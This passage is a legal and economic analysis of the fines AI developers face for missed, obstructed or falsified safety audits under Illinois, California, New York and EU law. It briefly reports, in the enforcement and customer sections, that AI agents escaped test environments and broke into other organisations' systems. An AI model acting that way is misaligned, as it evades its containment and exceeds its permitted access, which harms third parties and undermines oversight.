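The closest European equivalent to skipping an audit would be skipping outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation, including adversarial testing, but doesn't expressly require outsiders to do it. The voluntary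 code of practice does call for signatories to use independent evaluators in most cases. A provider that had tested its model only internally could therefore contest a fine, although one that had signed the code would be in a weaker position.

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under the code. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The article also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the EU's term for a charge that builds up until a company complies, but it empowers the Commission to impose only fines.

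The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for imposing fines. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It must impose any fine within five years of the conduct, or within five years of the end of the conduct if it continued. Each information request about the conduct restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

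### Enforcement in Europe by December 2026

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For models on the market before August 2025, PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that enforcement starts only in August 2027.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests within a month of gaining its powers. The lawyer Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published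 detailed summaries of their training data.

In early November, the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said information requests are always the first step and that investigations are also possible. Later that month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move on to evaluations, and then to fines and removing models from the market. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under Article 101 by early December 2026.

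The European Commission may take a while to issue its first fine to a frontier AI developer, judging by its record under the Digital Services Act, where fines can reach 6% of turnover. It opened an investigation into scams on Meta's platforms in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026, according to the news report *Meta faces fines* (2026).

The Commission moved faster against the shopping platform Temu. It opened an investigation in October 2024 and fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products, as reported in Fakti.bg's *EC: Temu does not adequately check the safety of goods*. A fine of that size would be the maximum for a company with a turnover of about €3.3 billion, but Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings, has more than ten times that turnover. The Commission may therefore also fine AI developers well below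 the maximum.

### The maximum fines compared with revenue

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with no higher maximum for repeated violations, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's RAISE Act has the same two maximum penalties as Illinois, $1 million and $3 million, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

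California legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York's later cut, also tenfold, brought its penalties closer to California's.

Anthropic is a useful test of these maximums because it has published its accounts in preparation for selling shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, it booked revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Multiplying that quarter by four gives an annual run rate of $68 billion. The table assumes that a euro is worth $1.15.

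| Law | Maximum per violation | Share of $500 million | Share of Anthropic's booked 2025 revenue | Share of Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.0015% |
| Illinois SB 315 and New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.02%, then 0.07% | 0.0015%, then 0.004% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3.5% ($17 million) | 3% ($138 million) | 3% ($2 billion) |

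At its run rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue in less than eight minutes. The $28 million total for two missed audits would be less than four hours' revenue. The American maximum fines are noticeable for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, but they shrink relative to its revenue as it grows.

Neither Illinois nor the EU uses a run rate in its law. "Preceding financial year" in Article 101 probably means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law, so a slow investigation would raise the maximum fine for a fast-growing company. A decision in December 2026 would use Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and the maximum would be about $138 million. A decision in January 2027 would use its 2026 revenue, which had already reached $33.24 billion by the end of September, so the maximum would be at least $997 million.

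Turnover also works better than profit as a basis for fines on AI developers. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, most of it from accounting adjustments, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). A fine capped at a share of profit would have been zero.

Only Illinois penalises a missed audit as such. But if a developer used one framework for Illinois, California and New York and promised a yearly audit in it, skipping the audit could break the framework rule in each state. A developer with no earlier violations could then be fined up to $6 million in total for the first missed audit, with up to $4 million in Illinois and $1 million each in California and New York.

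### When a fine is large enough to deter

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from breaking the law with the expected punishment. In its simplest form, a fine deters a breach only if

*p × F > G*

where *p* is the probability that the authorities detect the breach and win a penalty, *F* is the size of the fine, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. A fine of $3 million with a 10% chance of detection deters only breaches worth less than $300,000.

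For a missed audit, *p* should be high, because a journalist could check the websites of the large frontier developers on the state's list in an afternoon. The lack of a completion date leaves some doubt, so suppose *p* is 90%. The expected cost of skipping the audit would then be at most $0.9 million the first time and $2.7 million each later time.

The gain from skipping an audit includes the auditor's fee, but no public estimate of the cost of a frontier AI audit seems to exist yet. As a rough illustration, six people working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks at $400 an hour would cost about $1.15 million. At that price, a developer would save a little money by skipping the first audit but lose money by skipping later ones. The real fee could be several times higher, since the largest American companies often pay their financial auditors more than $10 million a year. If an AI audit cost $5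 million, a developer would save money by skipping it every year and paying the maximum fine.

A corrupted audit is harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose managers delete a few access logs before the auditor arrives, the auditor finds nothing wrong, and the developer publishes a report on time stating that it "substantially complied". The state would probably discover the deletion only if an employee came forward or a later incident led investigators back to the logs.

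The gain may also be much larger than an auditor's fee. Suppose an honest finding would have delayed a new model by a month, and that model would have brought in 1% of the company's revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, the delay would cost about $57 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the fine would have to be more than $1.1 billion to make the deletion unprofitable. Illinois allows $3 million for a repeated violation. The 1% and 5% are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even if the state caught half of such cases, the fine would have to exceed $113 million.

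Article 101 could produce a fine of this size. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matched its third, its 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion and the maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion. But the Commission would first have to find the breach, and then impose most of the maximum. Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. According to the open letter that Uuk describes, the most demanding European duties rest on companies' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

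A developer with something to hide already has a reason to prefer a corrupted audit to a missing one, because corruption is much harder to detect. Raising the fine for missed audits would strengthen that preference unless the penalty for corruption, or the chance of discovering it, also rose.

### Would customers punish a developer more than a court?

Companies sometimes obey the law even when breaking it would be cheaper, and the publicity from a small fine may matter more to a developer than the fine itself. If a company with a revenue run rate of $68 billion lost 0.1% of its sales, it would lose $68 million a year, more than 20 times the maximum Illinois fine for a repeated violation.

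This would most plausibly happen through procurement. Business customers already ask many software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, an independent examination of security controls that no general American law requires. If banks and government agencies also asked for the Illinois audit report, a developer without one could lose contracts. According to Mint, Anthropic has built much of its business around such enterprise clients.

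However, a purchasing department may struggle to judge whether a report is honest, though it can easily check that one exists. Pressure from customers would therefore work best against missing audits, which the state can already detect. Customers who depend on one developer's models may also have few alternatives. In the third quarter of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to about $17 billion. This doesn't suggest that customers are quick to leave, but it is weak evidence because demand was growing quickly anyway and might have grown faster without the incidents.

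Harm to a developer's reputation also depends partly on enforcement. Customers may not know that a developer broke the audit rules until the attorney general sues, and a public judgment would be harder to dismiss than a critical news story. A $1 million penalty could therefore cost a developer much more than $1 million. The harm to its reputation would be smaller if the attorney general settled and let the developer pay without admitting a violation.

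## Refusing access to an auditor or obstructing the audit

The Illinois Act gives the auditor a right to see the developer's records, but denying that right isn't one of the violations that Section 25 penalises. A developer that hires an auditor and then withholds important documents may therefore owe no penalty, unless a court decides that it never had the audit the Act requires. Federal laws on financial auditing and aircraft certification forbid obstruction directly, and the government can enforce them against the individuals responsible as well as the company.

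Suppose an auditor asks in September 2028 for the results of every test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could obstruct the audit in several ways:

| Form | What the developer does | Closest rule in the Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Tells the auditor that the results are too sensitive to show to outsiders | The auditor's right of access |
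| Delay | Hands over the results in the last week of the auditor's contract | None, because the Act sets no dates for access or for finishing the audit |
| Narrowing the scope | Hires the auditor under a contract that excludes biological risks | The audit must cover compliance with Section 10 |
| Pressure | Warns that it will hire another firm next year if the report is critical | Payment may not depend on the results |
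| Destruction of records | Deletes the results of the tests that the model failed | None for most test records |

### What the auditor may see

Section 10(d)(1) of the Illinois General Assembly's Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work. The only materials the Act names are the unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published under it. Refusing to show the auditor the unredacted frontier AI framework would therefore be a clear breach. The developer and auditor can disagree about whether other materials are reasonably necessary, and the Act doesn't specify who decides.

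The auditor's best argument for access would be that it must explain the rationale for any deviation. It can't explain why managers released a model early without seeing the emails or minutes that record the decision, so a developer would struggle to justify withholding them.

"Materials" is a narrow word, though. Auditors learn a lot from interviewing staff and watching systems run, but the Act doesn't mention interviews, visits or access to the model itself. The EU's more thorough Digital Services Act requires platforms to give their auditors access to data and premises, answer their questions, and "refrain from hampering, unduly influencing or undermining the performance of the audit". As in Illinois, those auditors are private firms paid by the company they audit, so Illinois could have used the same wording.

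An Illinois developer may impose security protocols on how the auditor sees the materials, such as on-premises review and limits on note-taking, but these don't entitle it to withhold the materials. However, the list of permitted protocols is open-ended, and the Act doesn't expressly require them to be reasonable. A developer could, for example, make the auditor read 10,000 pages on a single computer available for two hours a day. At two minutes a page, that would take 167 working days. The auditor could argue that such a protocol denies the access that the same paragraph of the Act guarantees.

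Developers will sometimes have a legitimate reason to refuse access, such as legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. The Act doesn't mention privilege, but the law firm Cooley advises developers to review its role before their first audit. American courts often hold that a company waives the privilege in its lawyers' advice by showing that advice to an outside auditor, so a developer could worry that opponents in a later lawsuit would get it too. But a developer could also send its most awkward safety discussions through its lawyers to keep them from the auditor. Legislators could reduce both problems by providing that disclosure to the auditor doesn't waive the privilege, although federal courts might not always follow a state rule.

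SB 1047's access clause was similar. The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials "as necessary", and the bill didn't expressly allow developers to impose security protocols. Enforcement differed more. The attorney general could have sued over any violation of the bill, including a refusal of access, and a judge could have ordered the developer to open its files. A fine would still have required harm or an imminent threat. California could also have used binding audit rules to settle in advance what auditors were entitled to see.

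SB 1047 might have protected an auditor who complained to the attorney general. Its whistleblower section counted contractors as employees if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm", which arguably describes a safety auditor. The Illinois Act protects only the developer's own employees.

### Is an obstructed audit a missed audit?

Section 25 refers to an independent audit "as required by subsection (d)". The attorney general could argue that such an audit must include the access that subsection (d) guarantees, so an audit done without the necessary materials doesn't count. The word "independent" supports this argument, because an auditor who sees only what the client selects is hardly independent of the client. On any other reading, violating the right of access would carry no penalty.

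The developer would reply that a third party did perform an audit and signed a report. Legislators left obstruction out of the list of violations. The developer could also point out that the auditor must report material deviations from Section 10, which contains the right of access. On this view, an audit fulfills its purpose under the Act if the report records that documents were missing.

The outcome would probably depend on how much the developer withheld. If it withheld three emails out of thousands, and the auditor could still judge compliance, a court would be unlikely to find that no audit had taken place. The attorney general's case would be much stronger if the auditor couldn't say whether the developer had substantially complied, because that is the first thing the report must describe. A contract that excluded biological risks would also be easy to challenge, since the audit must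 cover all of Section 10.

Pressure on the auditor is harder to fit into this argument. A threat to withhold the fee for a critical report would breach the ban on payment that depends on the results. A threat to hire another auditor next year is different, because the developer would still pay for this year's work in full. In that case, the attorney general would have to argue that the audit was no longer independent, and the best witness would be an auditor who had given in to the threat.

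If the developer's framework promised full cooperation with auditors, obstructing them would violate the framework. That would give the attorney general a simpler case, so a cautious developer would not make the promise.

### When the auditor qualifies the report or resigns

An auditor that can't get enough evidence has three main options. It can qualify its report by stating a conclusion that excludes the matters it couldn't examine, disclaim by declining to reach any conclusion, or resign.

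In Illinois, the public would at least learn of a refusal from a qualified report. The fact that a developer refused access is rarely a trade secret or a security risk, so the developer would have little basis for redacting the auditor's complaint. The Act requires the report to describe the information the auditor reviewed, but doesn't expressly require a list of what the auditor asked for and didn't get. The Digital Services Act requires an auditor who couldn't examine something or reach an opinion to explain why.

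American financial regulators are stricter. SEC staff do not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor qualified its opinion because the scope of the audit was limited. The company has to let the auditor finish the work or miss its filing deadline. A similar rule would help in Illinois by making clear that a badly obstructed audit counts as a missed one. The attorney general may be able to argue for this from the Act's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards", since the accounting standards with that name require auditors to qualify or disclaim their opinion when they lack sufficient evidence. But those standards don't determine whether the client has met its legal duty.

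The Act doesn't require the developer or the auditor to tell Illinois if the auditor resigns before signing a report, so the state may not find out. The next auditor may never learn why the first one left. A listed company, by contrast, must announce its financial auditor's resignation within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor, including any about the audit's scope. The departing auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, which the company must file publicly.

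### Improper influence on financial auditors

Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the closest American precedent, because it protects private auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays. It makes it unlawful for a company's officers and directors, or anyone acting under their direction, to "fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate, or mislead" the accountant auditing the company's financial statements. The prohibition applies only if they act for the purpose of making those statements materially misleading. Congress directed the SEC to write the detailed rules.

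The SEC responded with Rule 13b2-2(b), which it explained in *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003). The rule goes further than the statute's wording suggests, because it applies to a person who "knew or should have known" that the conduct, if successful, could make the accounts materially misleading. Carelessness is therefore enough. The SEC gave the example of an officer who hides his own embezzlement by stopping an auditor from carrying out a procedure. A test that required the purpose of making the accounts misleading might not cover him, because his purpose is to conceal a theft.

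The rule also covers failed attempts and people outside the company. Someone can act under a director's "direction" without working for the company, so the rule can apply to a customer who sends the auditor a false confirmation, a lawyer who presses the auditor to do less, or even another partner at the audit firm. It can also apply before the audit begins, for example if a director offers a firm the job on condition that it skips procedures that auditing standards require.

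The SEC's examples of possible improper influence include:

- bribes, and offers of future work or employment;
- a misleading legal analysis;
- a threat to cancel the firm's contracts if it objects to the company's accounting;
- an attempt to have a partner removed from the audit for objecting;
- blackmail and physical threats.

Commenters suggested adding undue time pressure, late information and managers who make themselves unavailable. The SEC agreed that each of these could break the rule in some circumstances. The rule therefore covers most of the ways an AI developer could obstruct an auditor. It is harder to apply to an open refusal, because a manager who simply says no hasn't necessarily coerced or misled anyone, but the policy on incomplete audits deals with many of those cases.

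*15 USC 7242* gives the SEC exclusive authority to enforce Section 303 in civil cases, so investors can't sue under it. The SEC can seek civil penalties against individuals. If the breach is willful, prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, with a maximum sentence for an individual of 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

Clear cases of pressure alone are hard to find. The law firm King & Spalding describes a March 2025 suit under Rule 13b2-2 against Glen Leibowitz, a former chief financial officer, but the SEC accused him of lying to the auditor. In its *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the SEC found that a chief accounting officer named Stiehl and an audit firm had improperly interfered with his company's process for choosing an independent auditor, and that firm got the job as a result. An obstruction law that only protects auditors from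 interference would not cover an auditor that takes part in it.

### Why the federal audit crime wouldn't normally apply

Section 1516 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* makes it a crime to obstruct a federal audit, with up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that:

1. the defendant tried to influence, obstruct or impede a "Federal auditor" in the performance of official duties;
2. the defendant intended to deceive or defraud the United States;
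3. the duties related to a person, entity or program receiving more than $100,000 from the federal government in a year through contracts, grants or similar agreements (the section also covers some property securing federally backed loans).

An attempt to obstruct a federal audit can be a crime even if it fails. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Obstruction of Federal Audit*, an archived manual for prosecutors, notes that Congress seems to have expected courts to apply this law like other obstruction laws.

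A large AI developer could easily have $100,000 in federal contracts, but an Illinois audit would fail the first two tests. A federal auditor performs an audit "for or on behalf of the United States", but the Illinois auditor works under a contract with the developer to satisfy a state law. A manager who obstructed that audit would probably be trying to deceive the auditor, the public or the state, not the federal government.

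A pending case may show how far the definition of a federal auditor extends. In December 2025, a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor, on two counts under Section 1516 as well as fraud charges. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), she hid security weaknesses in a cloud platform from outside assessors during audits in 2020 and 2021, and told others to conceal the system's true state during tests and demonstrations. These are allegations, and she is presumed innocent. According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in February 2026 she asked prosecutors for more detail about the charges.

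Cloud companies normally hire and pay these assessors, much as AI developers will in Illinois. But federal agencies use the assessments to decide whether a system is safe for government data. SecurityWeek quotes a disclosure by Accenture that describes the assessor as "evaluating on behalf of the US government". If the courts accept that description, a private firm paid by the audited company can be a federal auditor. That wouldn't cover audits in Illinois, which serve a state law. It could cover audits of AI developers if Congress required them and federal agencies relied on the reports.

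Prosecutors rarely use the section. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that tracks federal enforcement, lists two convictions for part of fiscal year 2026 on its page *Obstruction of Federal audit*.

### Interfering with aircraft inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers such as Boeing use a unit of their own employees to carry out some inspections and approvals, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Members of the unit act for the regulator, but the manufacturer pays them, so they are even more exposed to pressure than an outside auditor.

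After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress passed a law in 2020 that added 49 U.S.C. 44742. It forbids supervisors at makers of large airplanes from interfering with members of company units that do work for the FAA. Interference includes harassment, threats and similar behaviour that a reasonable person would conclude was intended to improperly influence a member's work, as well as giving members duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. Members must report interference to a designated office in the company, which must investigate and pass the reports to the FAA.

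Supervisors who break the ban face a civil penalty that appears to be very small. The general clause that sets the amount caps it at $1,100 for an individual, before adjustment for inflation. The FAA can still bring larger cases against the company under other rules.

In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the plane didn't meet the standards. Michigan Public (2025) reported at the time that Boeing said it was reviewing the proposal.

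The amount also covered hundreds of quality violations, Boeing's presentation of two unairworthy aircraft for certification, and conduct related to the door panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, so it doesn't show how large a penalty the pressure alone would bring. The FAA's statement doesn't mention Section 44742 or describe the employee as a supervisor, so the agency may have relied on an older rule that makes the company responsible for preventing interference. The FAA said it had used its maximum statutory authority, yet the total was about 0.005% of Boeing's 2024 revenue of $66.5 billion.

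Boeing had already faced similar allegations in August 2020, when the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million, alleging that managers had pressured or interfered with FAA designees in South Carolina. Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle what appear to be the same two cases, and the FAA said that the 2020 law would allow it to impose greater penalties. Even so, an aviation inspector, unlike the Illinois auditor, has a channel through which reports of interference reach the regulator.

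### Refusing the European Commission

The EU AI Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing the Commission access to a model as for breaching the Act's safety duties. The Commission has to prove only that the refusal was intentional or negligent, not that the model was dangerous or that the provider was hiding anything.

Equal maximums matter because a company will prefer to refuse access if the fine for refusing is much lower than the fine for what an inspector would find. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and its request must state a deadline and warn of the possible fine. The provider therefore knows what it has to supply and when, whereas an Illinois developer may have only an email from its auditor and may disagree with the auditor about what "reasonably necessary" means.

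However, this rule protects the Commission and the experts it appoints, not auditors the developer hires. The Digital Services Act similarly protects private auditors, since a platform that hampers one breaks the Act and risks a fine.

### Would an obstruction offence punish ordinary disagreements?

Clients and auditors frequently argue about scope, often for good reasons. An AI developer might refuse to let an auditor copy model weights, or object that repeating an expensive test would add nothing. If every refusal risked prosecution, managers might hand over dangerous material to protect themselves, or let lawyers answer every question. This danger is greater in AI than in accounting because nobody has settled what a competent safety audit needs to examine.

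The SEC heard similar objections in 2003, when some commenters feared that its rule would discourage third parties from talking to auditors and companies from debating accounting questions with them. The SEC answered that earlier law already prohibited most of the conduct the rule covered, and that it didn't intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes or people who "actively debate accounting or auditing issues". It also accepted that a company may have legitimate reasons to replace an auditor. This is only partly reassuring, because a negligence standard relies heavily on the regulator to show restraint.

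The precedents have better safeguards in their wording. Under the SEC's rule, the conduct must be capable of making the accounts materially misleading, so a quarrel over irrelevant documents doesn't break it. Section 1516 requires an intent to deceive or defraud, and the aviation law's rule on threats and harassment covers only blatant or egregious behaviour. An AI law could combine these approaches. A developer that refused a written request would have to give its reasons, and the state agency or a neutral expert would rule on them within a few weeks. A developer that ignored the ruling would face a civil penalty. Criminal charges would be available only against someone who obstructed an auditor in order to hide a material deviation, so a manager who refused in good faith would not face them, even if the ruling went against the developer.

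### What the precedents have in common

The three American precedents specify whom they protect and what act they forbid, include a test of the offender's state of mind or apparent intent, and allow sanctions against individuals. The European rules do not provide for sanctions against individuals.

| Law | Protected person | Forbidden act | Mental state | Maximum sanction on an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
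| Section 303 and Rule 13b2-2(b) | Accountant auditing a company's financial statements | Coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing | Knew or should have known that the accounts could become misleading | 20 years and $5 million if willful; otherwise civil penalties |
| 18 U.S.C. 1516 | Auditor acting for the United States | Trying to influence, obstruct or impede | Intent to deceive or defraud the United States | 5 years and a fine |
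| 49 U.S.C. 44742 | Employee certifying aircraft for the FAA | Interference by a supervisor | For threats and harassment, apparent intent to influence improperly | Small civil penalty |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and its experts | Failing to give access to a model | Intent or negligence | None; the fine falls on the company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor, through a right of access and a rule on fees | None named | None stated | None |

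The Illinois Act has only part of the first element. It identifies the auditor and gives it a right to materials, but doesn't forbid anyone to obstruct it. The Act also doesn't specify a mental state, so if a court treated an obstructed audit as a missed one, the attorney general wouldn't have to prove intent. But only the company could then owe the penalty. A manager who told staff to hide test results from the auditor would face no personal sanction under the Act.

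## False statements to auditors and in audit reports

Even an auditor with full access to a developer's records relies on staff to explain them, and staff can lie. The auditor can also lie, and so can the developer when it describes the audit to the public. The Illinois Act treats these acts very differently:

| Act | Example | Who could be fined under the Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer misleads the auditor | A manager claims that staff ran a safety test when they didn't | Probably the developer |
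| The auditor signs a false report | The auditor knows the test is missing but certifies compliance | Nobody, for the signature itself |
| The developer misdescribes the audit to the public | The public summary claims that the auditor found no deviations when it found two | The developer |

### What Section 10(f) bans

Section 10(f) of the Illinois General Assembly's Act forbids all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frontier AI framework. But Section 25 allows penalties only against large developers, so a smaller developer that makes such a statement about catastrophic risk violates the Act but can't be fined under it.

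The exception for good-faith statements applies only if the statement was also reasonable, so a developer that sincerely but carelessly makes a false claim to have tested every model can still break the rule. Illinois is stricter here than the criminal laws discussed below, under which an honest but careless speaker commits no offence. The Act doesn't specify who has to prove good faith, though courts often put that burden on whoever relies on an exception.

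### Does the ban cover what a developer tells its auditor?

Section 10(f) bans false statements without specifying who must receive them. The attorney general would argue that "a statement" means any statement, including a private one to an auditor. Elsewhere in Section 10, legislators wrote "publish on its website" when they meant something public, and they could have limited subsection (f) the same way. Section 25 also lists a false statement separately from a failure to publish or transmit a compliant document, which suggests that the ban extends beyond published documents. If private statements didn't count, a developer could lie to the state emergency management agency in a phone call without violating subsection (f).

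The developer would reply that Illinois legislators weren't thinking about auditors when they wrote the ban. They copied it from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has no audit requirement. They then added detailed rules on the auditor's access, fees and conflicts of interest, but no duty to tell the auditor the truth. A ban on every false statement to anyone would also cover an engineer's careless message to a colleague, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended. A court might therefore limit the ban to statements made to the public and the government.

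The attorney general has the better argument. The word "materially" already addresses the concern about careless messages, because courts usually treat a falsehood as material only if it could influence the recipient's decision. A colleague may do nothing with a careless message, but an auditor will use the developer's answer to decide whether it has complied. A developer could still contest this reading for years, and legislators could settle the question by adding the words "including to an auditor".

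### What the ban leaves out

Even if the ban covers statements to auditors, it applies only to certain subjects, and only to statements. It probably doesn't cover:

- a false claim that the developer has no financial interest in the audit firm;
- a false account of why the developer dismissed its previous auditor;
- an understated revenue figure that keeps a company below the $500 million threshold for audits;
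- silence, unless it makes something else the developer has told the auditor misleading.

A court could stretch "management of catastrophic risk" to cover some of these, since choosing an honest auditor is arguably part of managing risk. An altered test log would probably count as a false statement because the developer presents it to the auditor as a true record, but deleting the log is harder to describe as a statement.

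The Act's penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement also applies for each day that a developer leaves false information in a statement uncorrected. The agency can impose this penalty after notice and a hearing, without going to court. The total penalty for a wrong office address left uncorrected for 1,001 days could therefore exceed the maximum fine for a first lie about catastrophic risk. A daily penalty would suit false statements to auditors quite well, because it would give a developer a reason to correct them before the auditor signs.

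### When the auditor lies

The lead auditor must certify the results of the Illinois audit, but the Act has no penalty for a false certification because Section 25 applies only to large developers. SB 1047 would have allowed fines for auditors who lied, although its penalty clause was badly drafted.

The attorney general may still be able to act against the developer. If the developer knowingly published a false report, it arguably adopted the auditor's false statement as its own. As with an obstructed audit, a court might also decide that the audit wasn't the independent one that the Act requires. But if the auditor deceived the developer too, for example by inventing test results to save time, the developer would have a good-faith defence for repeating them, and there might be no one to fine.

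Section 30 leaves other laws in force, so the auditor could still face a lawsuit for fraud or breach of contract. In its analysis of AB 1405, the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization warned that auditors might become co-defendants in lawsuits over harm caused by AI if someone challenged their audits as incomplete or inaccurate. The risk of being sued may encourage auditors to work carefully, but such lawsuits usually begin after the harm.

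The April 2025 version of California's AB 1405 prohibited an AI auditor from "knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law Newsom signed, which CalMatters reproduces, omits that ban. It instead requires registered auditors to exercise independent, objective and impartial judgment in reporting their findings, and to sign a statement that they conducted the audit in accordance with the law. Removing the ban may not have made much difference, because a deliberate lie would almost certainly breach the duty of objective judgment.

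AB 1405's bigger weakness is its sanctions, which don't include a fine. After someone reports a violation, the state's Government Operations Agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general "or other appropriate enforcement authority". Before removal, the agency must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. An auditor that lied might therefore keep its registration by correcting the report after being caught. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the agency notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

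From January 2029, an auditor must be registered to offer or conduct the audits that AB 1405 covers, so removal from the registry would bar a firm from that market. It probably wouldn't stop the firm from auditing the same developer under Illinois law. The registry may open earlier than the statute requires, because Newsom ordered the agency in September 2026 to speed up its work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) gives two different deadlines for this, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

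Financial auditors face heavier sanctions. In May 2024, the SEC accused the American audit firm BF Borgers and its owner of falsely claiming that the firm's audits met professional standards. The firm's work appeared in more than 1,500 SEC filings. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted permanent bans from auditing public companies.

In Britain, section 507 of the Companies Act 2006, as reproduced by Better Regulation, makes it a crime for auditors to knowingly or recklessly cause their report on a company's accounts to include anything materially misleading, false or deceptive. It is also a crime for them to knowingly or recklessly omit a required statement that they couldn't obtain necessary information. The penalty is a fine. Because the same conduct can also lead to professional discipline, the government has published guidance for regulators and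 prosecutors, *Companies Act 2006*, on handling such cases.

### Lying to a financial auditor

Paragraph (a) of SEC Rule 13b2-2 covers false statements and is separate from the rule on pressure discussed in the previous section. According to the text published by the SEC, it forbids a director or officer of a listed company to make, or cause someone else to make, "a materially false or misleading statement to an accountant" in connection with an audit of the accounts or a filing with the SEC. Deloitte's *Regulation 13b-2* shows that the rule also covers omitting a material fact that the accountant needs in order not to be misled by what the company has said.

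The rule doesn't mention the speaker's state of mind, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether the SEC must prove scienter, an intent to deceive. *A Compromise* (Shaffer, 2017) argues that the SEC should have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, but not scienter. A criminal case requires more. Prosecutors accused Prabhat Goyal, a former finance chief of the software company Network Associates, of lying to the company's auditor in letters about its accounting. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2010 because the evidence didn't show that he had knowingly misled anyone.

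Paragraph (a) covers only directors and officers, but auditors often interview other people. Paragraph (b), the SEC's rule on pressure, partly fills this gap because it also covers people who mislead the auditor at the direction of an officer or director. An employee who lies on their own initiative, perhaps to hide a mistake they made, may fall outside both paragraphs.

British law is simpler. Section 501 of the Companies Act, in *Part 16 Audit*, makes it an offence for anyone to knowingly or recklessly give a company's auditor a statement that is materially misleading, false or deceptive. The statement can be oral or written, but it must convey information or explanations that the auditor requires or is entitled to require. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, a fine, or both. Since a 2004 reform, auditors have been able to demand answers from employees as well as directors (*Part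 1 Auditors, accounts, directors' liabilities and investigations*), so an engineer or middle manager can commit the offence.

Section 501 seems to have led to little enforcement. *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, published in November 2021 by ICAEW, the English accountants' professional body, criticised how weakly these provisions were enforced and asked why there were so few successful cases. The offence may still deter some people, since auditors can remind an evasive manager that lying to them is a crime. But an AI law that copied Section 501 without giving anyone the job of investigating breaches would probably produce few cases too.

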